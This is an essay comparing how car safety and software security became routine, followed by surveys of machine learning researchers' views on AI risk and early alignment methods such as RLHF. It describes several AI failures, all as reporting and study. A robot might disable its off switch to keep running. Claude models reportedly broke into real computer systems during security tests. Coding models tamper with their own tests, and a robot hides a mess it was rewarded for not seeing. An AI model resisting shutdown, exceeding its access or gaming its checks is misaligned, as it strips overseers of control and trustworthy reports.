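The industry still fought individual standards. In 1969 federal regulators proposed that cars should protect people even if they didn't fasten a seat belt, which in practice meant airbags. Carmakers objected that airbags were expensive and unproven. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon about safety rules. For a while, carmakers could comply by installing a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that Congress banned regulators from requiring it.

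In 1977 the Carter administration issued a rule requiring either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981 because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could detach. State Farm, an insurer that paid for crash injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost," and that if detachable belts were the problem, the regulators should at least have considered requiring airbags.

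In 1991 Congress finally passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. Chrysler, which Iacocca now ran, was already advertising them. The industry's doubts had some basis, though. Early airbags inflated so hard that they killed some children and small adults. NHTSA counts more than 290 such deaths between 1990 and 2008, but estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

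Crash ratings gave companies a reason to do better than the law required. In 1979 NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than the federal standard required, and publishing the results. It later turned the results into star ratings so that buyers could compare cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added tests of its own.

Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Most of the first luxury cars it tried did badly, and companies strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side being tested. The institute then began rating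 the passenger's side too, and companies soon improved it.

### Peltzman's objection

In 1966 there were about 5.5 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By 2025 the rate had fallen 80%, to 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). But it had also been falling for decades before the 1966 safety law, apart from a rise in the early 1960s. Better roads, emergency medicine and stricter laws on drunk driving also contributed.

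The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the safety standards had helped. In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), he argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. If a car makes crashes less dangerous, drivers speed more because speeding is less risky for them. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. If drivers responded to the devices by having 20% more crashes of the same severity, the extra deaths would cancel the whole benefit.

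Peltzman used data from before the standards to predict how many people would have died without them, allowing for changes in factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. About as many people died as he predicted. Fewer died inside cars than he predicted, but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and took more risks.

His argument is sound as economics, and the effect he described is sometimes large. In a Munich taxi company in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them. Observers posing as passengers, who did not know which cabs had the brakes, noticed rougher driving in the cabs that had them. Drivers can feel better brakes on every trip, but they don't notice a collapsible steering column until a crash, so it is less likely to change how they drive.

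Later studies mostly reject the claim that drivers cancel the benefit completely. Critics pointed out that Peltzman's count of people killed outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing quickly. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found that the standards had saved many more people inside cars than riskier driving could have killed outside them. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that state seat belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving, though the laws saved fewer lives than the government had claimed.

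NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle improvements had cut the risk of dying in a vehicle by 56% between 1960 and 2012, and that seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved. The agency was evaluating its own rules, and it estimated how each device affected people in crashes without considering whether the device made crashes more common. The studies of driver behaviour suggest that the estimate is therefore somewhat too high, but not that the true figure is close to zero.

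### People who reported flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its designers didn't intend, such as run their own commands on someone else's computer. In the early 1990s, people who found flaws generally told the software company or a coordinating body and waited, but companies often did nothing. *That vulnerability is theoretical* (Jericho, 2017) recounts how a large company dismissed a flaw that the hacker group L0pht had reported. The group wrote a working attack, and around 1995 adopted the slogan "Making the theoretical practical since 1992."

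From 1993, researchers could publish details of security holes on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Critics complained that this gave attackers instructions. An article defending the practice, published by the computing association USENIX (1999), pointed out that opponents had predicted "a security Armageddon" and that six years later the internet hadn't collapsed. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, a member of L0pht known as Weld Pond had no doubt that companies would have left some problems unfixed for many months if nobody had planned to publish them. He added that companies responded very differently to researchers who promised to keep quiet than they did to him.

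Both sides were partly right. Attackers did use published flaws, and they harmed customers who were slow to update their software. But when a company received a private report, fixing the flaw cost money and ignoring it cost almost nothing. The threat of publication made ignoring it more expensive.

Some companies responded with legal threats. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard accused a group called SnoSoft of breaking copyright and computer crime laws after someone posted an attack based on a flaw the group had found. The company backed down after researchers and its own employees sent the chief executive many emails, according to PCWorld's *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce*.

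### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Security was a low priority at Microsoft before 2002, a former insider recalled in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012). In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself between machines, infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, spreading by email, web browsers and networks. Microsoft had already released fixes for the flaws, but many customers hadn't installed them. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look immediately for a different web server.

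On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees that security would take precedence over new features. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) describes this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and gives it a better chance of success than the others because it came from the top. The following month, the company stopped writing new code for its next server version of Windows while developers took security training and checked existing code. Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects, by eWeek's count. The halt reportedly cost about $100 million, and the new Windows came out late.

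*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by two people who worked on security at Microsoft, describes the process that made this kind of pause routine rather than a one-off. Each product team has an adviser from a central security team. At the design stage, the product team does "threat modeling," which means listing what an attacker might want from each part of the program, how the attacker could get at it, and what would stop them. Programmers then use tools that scan code for common errors and feed the software malformed input to see whether it breaks. Before release, the central team does its own review. If it finds many flaws, the product team has to find out why it missed them.

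By 2005 this process was becoming mandatory for any Microsoft software that handled personal information, connected to the internet or might be used in an organisation. Games for very young children were exempt. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) acknowledges that not all product teams welcomed the process and that those who introduced it often faced criticism. But product teams couldn't release their software without the security team's review, so they had much less freedom to ignore that team than product managers now have to ignore responsible AI staff.

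The central team existed before the worms. Its members knew what to do, and one of them, Michael Howard, had just co-written a book about secure programming. Howard recalls that he gave Gates a copy shortly before the memo and that Gates loved it. The worms and the customers' anger gave Gates a reason to let Microsoft's specialists interrupt work on the company's most important product, though the specialists learned little about security from them.

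### Paying for bug reports

Companies also stopped threatening the people who reported flaws and began to pay them. Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its web browser in 1995, but few others followed until Google started a programme for its Chrome browser in 2010. Microsoft resisted until 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways to bypass the defences in Windows.

The payments are cheap for the number of flaws they uncover. In 2013, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the reward programmes for Chrome and Firefox. Each had cost less than $600,000 over three years and had found roughly a quarter of the security flaws that the browser's developers fixed. Hiring one full-time researcher for each browser would have cost about as much. Rewards help a company find mistakes after its programmers have made them, but they don't make the company write better code.

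### Whether the software improved

The evidence on software flaws is much weaker than the evidence on road deaths. Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins in the year after it released Windows Server 2003 than in the year after Windows 2000. The new version's web server, whose predecessor Code Red had attacked, needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard, who helped create the process they were judging, call the results encouraging but say firm conclusions would be "premature".

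Windows Server 2003 still had many flaws after all the training and checking. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that was also present in that version. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) credits Microsoft with reducing the number of vulnerabilities in its operating systems, but such counts are hard to interpret. Researchers find more flaws when more of them are looking, so a count can rise while the software improves. Software has no equivalent of deaths per 100 million miles, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or how often attackers try each one.

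In 2019 a Microsoft engineer reported that mistakes in handling memory had made up about 70% of the company's security flaws every year for more than a decade. Training and checking had apparently not reduced these mistakes much more than other kinds. Google got a clearer result when it began writing new parts of Android, its phone software, in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of Android's security flaws that came from such errors fell from 76% to 24%, and their number also fell.

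Attacks also became harder, which matters more to customers than the number of flaws. Later versions of Windows turned on a firewall and automatic updates by default. Security experts inside and outside the company told Silicon UK, in *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, that the system had become harder to break into. But in 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers through a flaw in very old Windows code. The changes probably made Microsoft's software safer than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can say by how much.

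### The Cyber Resilience Act

Software security became routine at large companies without a law that required it. The European Union is now introducing such a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (European Union, 2024) brings the act in by stages. Rules for the bodies that will test products have applied since 11 June 2026, and manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. The remaining rules, including requirements to design products securely and supply security updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

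Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They have 24 hours after learning of the problem to send a warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to national response teams through a single website. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

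The day before the duty began, the German industry association Bitkom reported in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were prepared. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the German government found in its first review that reporting was working but that there were gaps in testing bodies and capacity. The first European standard to support the act came out only on 18 November. It is too early to know whether the act will reduce flaws, because the duties most likely to do that haven't started.

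### Comparing the two

| | Car safety | Software security |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | About 38,000 deaths a year by the early 1950s | The worms of 2001 |
| A usable measure | Injury records from the early 1950s, deaths per mile, later crash tests | Counts of flaws, which depend on how hard people look |
| An outside party able to impose costs | Congress and regulators from 1966, helped by insurers | Researchers who published flaws from 1993, large customers in 2001, the EU from 2026 |
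| Effect on sales | Unclear in 1956, positive once ratings existed | Poor security threatened sales in 2001 |
| Specialists inside the firm | At Ford from 1951 | At Microsoft before 2002 |

Cars were visibly harming people decades before researchers found a way to measure the injuries. Ford's specialists used the researchers' findings, but the safety campaign still didn't last through one bad sales season. The industry as a whole changed only when the law forced it to. In software, outsiders began publishing flaws first. Microsoft had specialists in place by the time the worms struck, but there is still no good way to measure security.

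Both changes seem to have required an outside party that could make inaction expensive. Microsoft changed course under pressure from its customers, so that party didn't have to be a government. Carmakers adopted the standards even though they believed safety didn't sell. Specialists inside the firm couldn't make the change alone, but without them the outside pressure might have produced little more than a recall or an apology. Microsoft turned a memo into a working process within about two years largely because it already employed people who knew how.

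Not every company needs outside pressure to make its cars safer. Volvo made three-point seat belts standard in its front seats in 1959, though no law required them, and let other carmakers use the design. Most American manufacturers didn't make them standard until the government required it.

Two successes are a poor basis for a general rule, because the same five conditions may have been present in cases where nothing changed. Pedestrian safety is one such case from the car industry. Pedestrian deaths on American roads rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2023 that vehicles with tall bonnets were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping bonnets. Phones, faster roads and poor lighting may also have contributed to the increase in deaths.

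The harm to pedestrians is visible, and engineers know how to measure it. Europe has required tests of how car fronts injure pedestrians since 2005, and the big American manufacturers employ people who design cars to pass them. But NHTSA didn't propose a comparable test for bonnets until 2024, so for two decades a company could sell a tall pickup in the United States without testing how it would injure pedestrians. Buyers had little reason to object, since a high bonnet mainly endangers other people.

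## What machine learning researchers think of alignment

Many people who work on alignment most fear losing control of a system more capable than its developers. Other machine learning researchers have disagreed about that fear for more than a decade, and they have to judge it mainly from arguments and forecasts. Car engineers in the 1950s, by contrast, could count road deaths, and software companies in 2001 could watch worms spread. Some alignment failures are just as visible, such as a coding model that tampers with its tests.

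### From Mars to the extinction statement

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that the problem might arise one day, but saw nothing useful to do about it yet.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered the objection that it is too early to worry about dangerous AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would suggest waiting. He also disputed Ng's comparison to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said AI companies were more like people planning to move humanity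 there without considering what anyone would breathe.

Ng's remark was closer to reasoned rejection than to denial, because he gave a reason that others could examine. But his reason depended on a forecast, and some prominent researchers' forecasts soon changed. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. That month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

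Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, put the probability of such a catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, put it at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both estimates. A list of famous signatories can't show which view is more common among the thousands of researchers who never make a public statement.

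### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest round, from October 2023, which 2,778 people answered. The team gave many of the questions to random subsets of respondents, to keep the survey short and test different wordings.

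About 70% of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from about half in 2016. Some respondents in each survey also read an argument by Stuart Russell that a capable system will pursue its objective at the expense of anything the objective leaves out, and will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because these help with almost any task. The share of these respondents who called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023.

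Most respondents in 2023 also thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now. A researcher can consistently hold all these views without ever working on alignment, so the surveys are much better evidence that researchers view the subject favorably than that they intend to work on it.

In the most widely reported result, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

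Many machine learning researchers who saw a substantial risk of disaster from advanced AI were still optimistic on balance. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and mentions that another team got 2% with a similar question. Support for safety research therefore grew without a matching rise in the typical estimate of the danger. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, but those categories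 cover much more than extinction.

AI Impacts' headline for the 2024 survey round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that expected dates moved closer again. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047.

### How much the wording matters

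Critics object to asking for a probability of extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the AI Impacts survey's framing and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They say that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk.

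Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Everyone who completed the survey answered two of four questions about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. Grace and colleagues also compared the people who took part with those who didn't, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

This shows that the figure didn't come from a single loaded question, but it is still unclear what the figure means. The question with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than AI causing it in any way, which had a median of 5%. Different random groups answered the two questions, so individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but people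 with firm estimates wouldn't produce this pattern.

The date forecasts are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything gave answers about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The extinction figure probably means that respondents consider extinction unlikely but far from negligible. That is still a striking view for engineers to hold about their own field, and it is much further from LeCun's position than his prominence might suggest.

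### A single greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London wanted to let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey, and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of those invited. Most respondents worked in universities or research organisations. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into categories, with up to three per answer.

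Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as a concern, and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues recognise this as a familiar pattern, in which people treat a technology and its creators as neutral and see the problem in how others use it. About 1.4% said nothing worried them, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

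Yet two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that only users matter, but more consistent with the interviews in which developers acknowledged harm and expected another team to deal with it, because respondents could agree with the statement without saying which creators are responsible or what they should give up.

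The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. One respondent wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The team filed that answer under "safety," a separate category from "existential risk" and "alignment and control." Together with "advanced AI" and "disempowerment," those three categories add up to 12%, more than three times the published figure, though the total would be somewhat lower if some answers fell into more than one category.

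The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction, while UCL asked for respondents' greatest worry. Suppose every researcher thought there was a 5% chance that AI would eventually cause extinction, but worried most about fake videos, which they were almost certain would distort the next election. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk as their greatest worry.

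Her answers may still seem odd, since a 5% chance of everyone dying sounds worse than a distorted election. She may worry more about what she can already see, or about what she could help prevent. Or she may have chosen 5% just as a small round number, and would be astonished if anyone acted on it. Finding out which explanation is right would require asking the same people both questions and then asking why their answers differed.

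The teams had different aims. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers are valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks now, not as predictions. That is a good reason to ask an open question, but a question that allows only one worry can't show that researchers dismiss the others. Similarly, a poll in which voters name housing as the top issue doesn't show that they don't care about war.

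Both surveys may also have drawn unrepresentative respondents. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a question much like AI Impacts', and the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers. They attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend. Neither survey's invitations were that selective, but the UCL team expects that people interested in its questions were more likely to answer.

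### The common objections

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagreed. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field chose the statements by using a language model to extract objections from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
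|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
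| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended, so their averages are at best a rough guide to the views of safety researchers in general.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and the off switch would work, and wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The division wasn't complete. Since 77% wanted researchers to be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

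Ng objected that the danger is distant. Russell's reply is strong if alignment takes decades, but weaker if nobody can do useful work until the dangerous systems exist. An engineer in 1900 could have worried about aircraft collisions without being able to design air traffic control. Many researchers also doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. If they are right, some of today's alignment work may not apply to the methods that do produce AGI. But current models already show some of the failures that alignment researchers study, and those need fixing whether or not these models lead to AGI.

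People who object that AI is only a tool often mention films in which machines become conscious and turn on people. Russell's argument doesn't require consciousness. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. One of Field's respondents objected that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives." That may be true of a model answering a single question, but companies now build agents that pursue a task over many steps, and the argument requires only an assigned task. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly such agents resist interruption.

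A robot that has a reason to stay on may be hard to turn off. Russell and three colleagues analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, a robot might be considering a plan that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot disables its switch and goes ahead, the expected value to her is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, leaving the switch alone would not raise the expected value, and would lower it if she might press the switch by mistake.

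Russell concludes that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. His example assumes that the owner can recognise a bad plan, but people may be unable to do this when a system is more capable than they are. Developers of large models also don't write down a probability for each thing their users might want. Pulling the plug works well today on a model running in one company's data centre, but it may not be reliable for more capable systems.

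Some researchers object that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. One told Field that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways." Attention and money are limited, so this can be a fair complaint about a particular budget, but it isn't a reason to think alignment is a false problem. Many researchers worry about both. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

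### Whether unfamiliarity explains unconcern

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The better measure of unfamiliarity is the 63% who had never heard of it or knew only the name. The remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

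People who knew alignment terms were less likely to accept some of the objections. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment, and safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs.

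People can also accept an idea without being familiar with the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of the thesis of instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have agreed while knowing no more than the name of the concept. Unfamiliarity also extended beyond safety, with 43% knowing no more than the name of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

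Field also tested whether reading about AI risk would raise participants' concern, as it should if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four passages: one by Russell, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of AI in the near future, or a WIRED article about preventing malicious use that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. When participants rated the statements again, their concern had risen slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The alarming passages had much the same effect as the WIRED article.

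Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also had less than five minutes with an argument they may have spent years rejecting. One complained that the author had extrapolated "naively from a graph," an objection to the evidence that more time with the same essay wouldn't resolve.

Longer conversations may do more. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and discussing their objections. In a follow-up survey several months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and around 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and participants may have wanted to please an interviewer who plainly cared about the subject. Even if their answers were accurate,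 the results suggest that researchers' beliefs are much easier to change than their behavior. Field also reports Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophical material.

### Opinions in 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence is old for machine learning research. Respondents answered AI Impacts' largest survey in October 2023, UCL's in the summer of 2024, and Field's between June 2024, when Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, and early 2025. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the UCL answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before giving an answer. At the time, about four in ten of UCL's respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% were in favour.

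More recent evidence suggests greater concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a stronger position than opposing the fastest possible development. But the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they can't measure how far opinion has moved.

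Researchers' reasons for concern have also become more specific. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and reported that those at top AI companies worried more about automating their own job than any other. They feared a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about a similar loop in a hypothetical future where machines could do everything. The median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that it would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

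By July 2026, alignment had become a question about company plans. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing such development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Because the statement asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign.

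Some individuals went much further. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that executives and senior researchers often soften this in the press. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Christiano had already worked on alignment for years, so he was revising how soon he expected trouble.

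Other researchers estimated the chance of extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) collected higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

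They also don't show what the typical researcher believes. Journalists look for people with something alarming to say, and a researcher who still thinks as Ng did in 2015 has little reason to announce it. Coxon's claim about his colleagues is more important than any single estimate, because if he is right, public statements understate the concern inside the companies. The large surveys can't test this, since most of UCL's respondents worked in universities and AI Impacts recruited through published papers, which many company researchers no longer write. An anonymous survey of the companies' technical staff could test it, especially if it asked the same people the same questions every year. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel of AI experts this way, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), so it can tell whether answers change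 because individuals change their minds or because different people respond.

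## Which alignment work has been adopted

Most machine learning researchers say they want more safety research, but surveys can't show which of it developers use. Developers use some of it in every major chatbot, some mainly in audits, and some only after an accident. The most widely adopted alignment work also improved products. Measures that slow a company down relative to its competitors are recent and mostly short.

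### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Early warnings about advanced AI gave engineers little to test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt et al., 2016) restated the concern as five machine learning problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (harmful side effects). If its developers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up (reward hacking). It can't ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from a few answers what to throw away (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and it should notice that habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

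*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) restated concerns about AI risk as technical problems, such as reward hacking, that researchers could study and publish on even if they thought talk of extinction was absurd. Like many technical reframings, it left out whether anyone should build very capable systems, but the problems it picked turned out to be real. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, but also to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task." The 2016 paper had illustrated this kind of problem with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box.

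### Training on human feedback

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this ability to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

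The method has two stages. First, a second model learns to give each clip or answer a score, *r*, that predicts people's choices:

Probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. When people choose B more often than predicted, training moves the two scores closer together. In the second stage, developers train the original model to produce answers that score well. For language models, they usually add a penalty for writing too differently from before, because otherwise the model may learn to produce strange text that the scoring model overrates.

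In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train the original. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, released later that year, and competitors trained their chatbots in much the same way.

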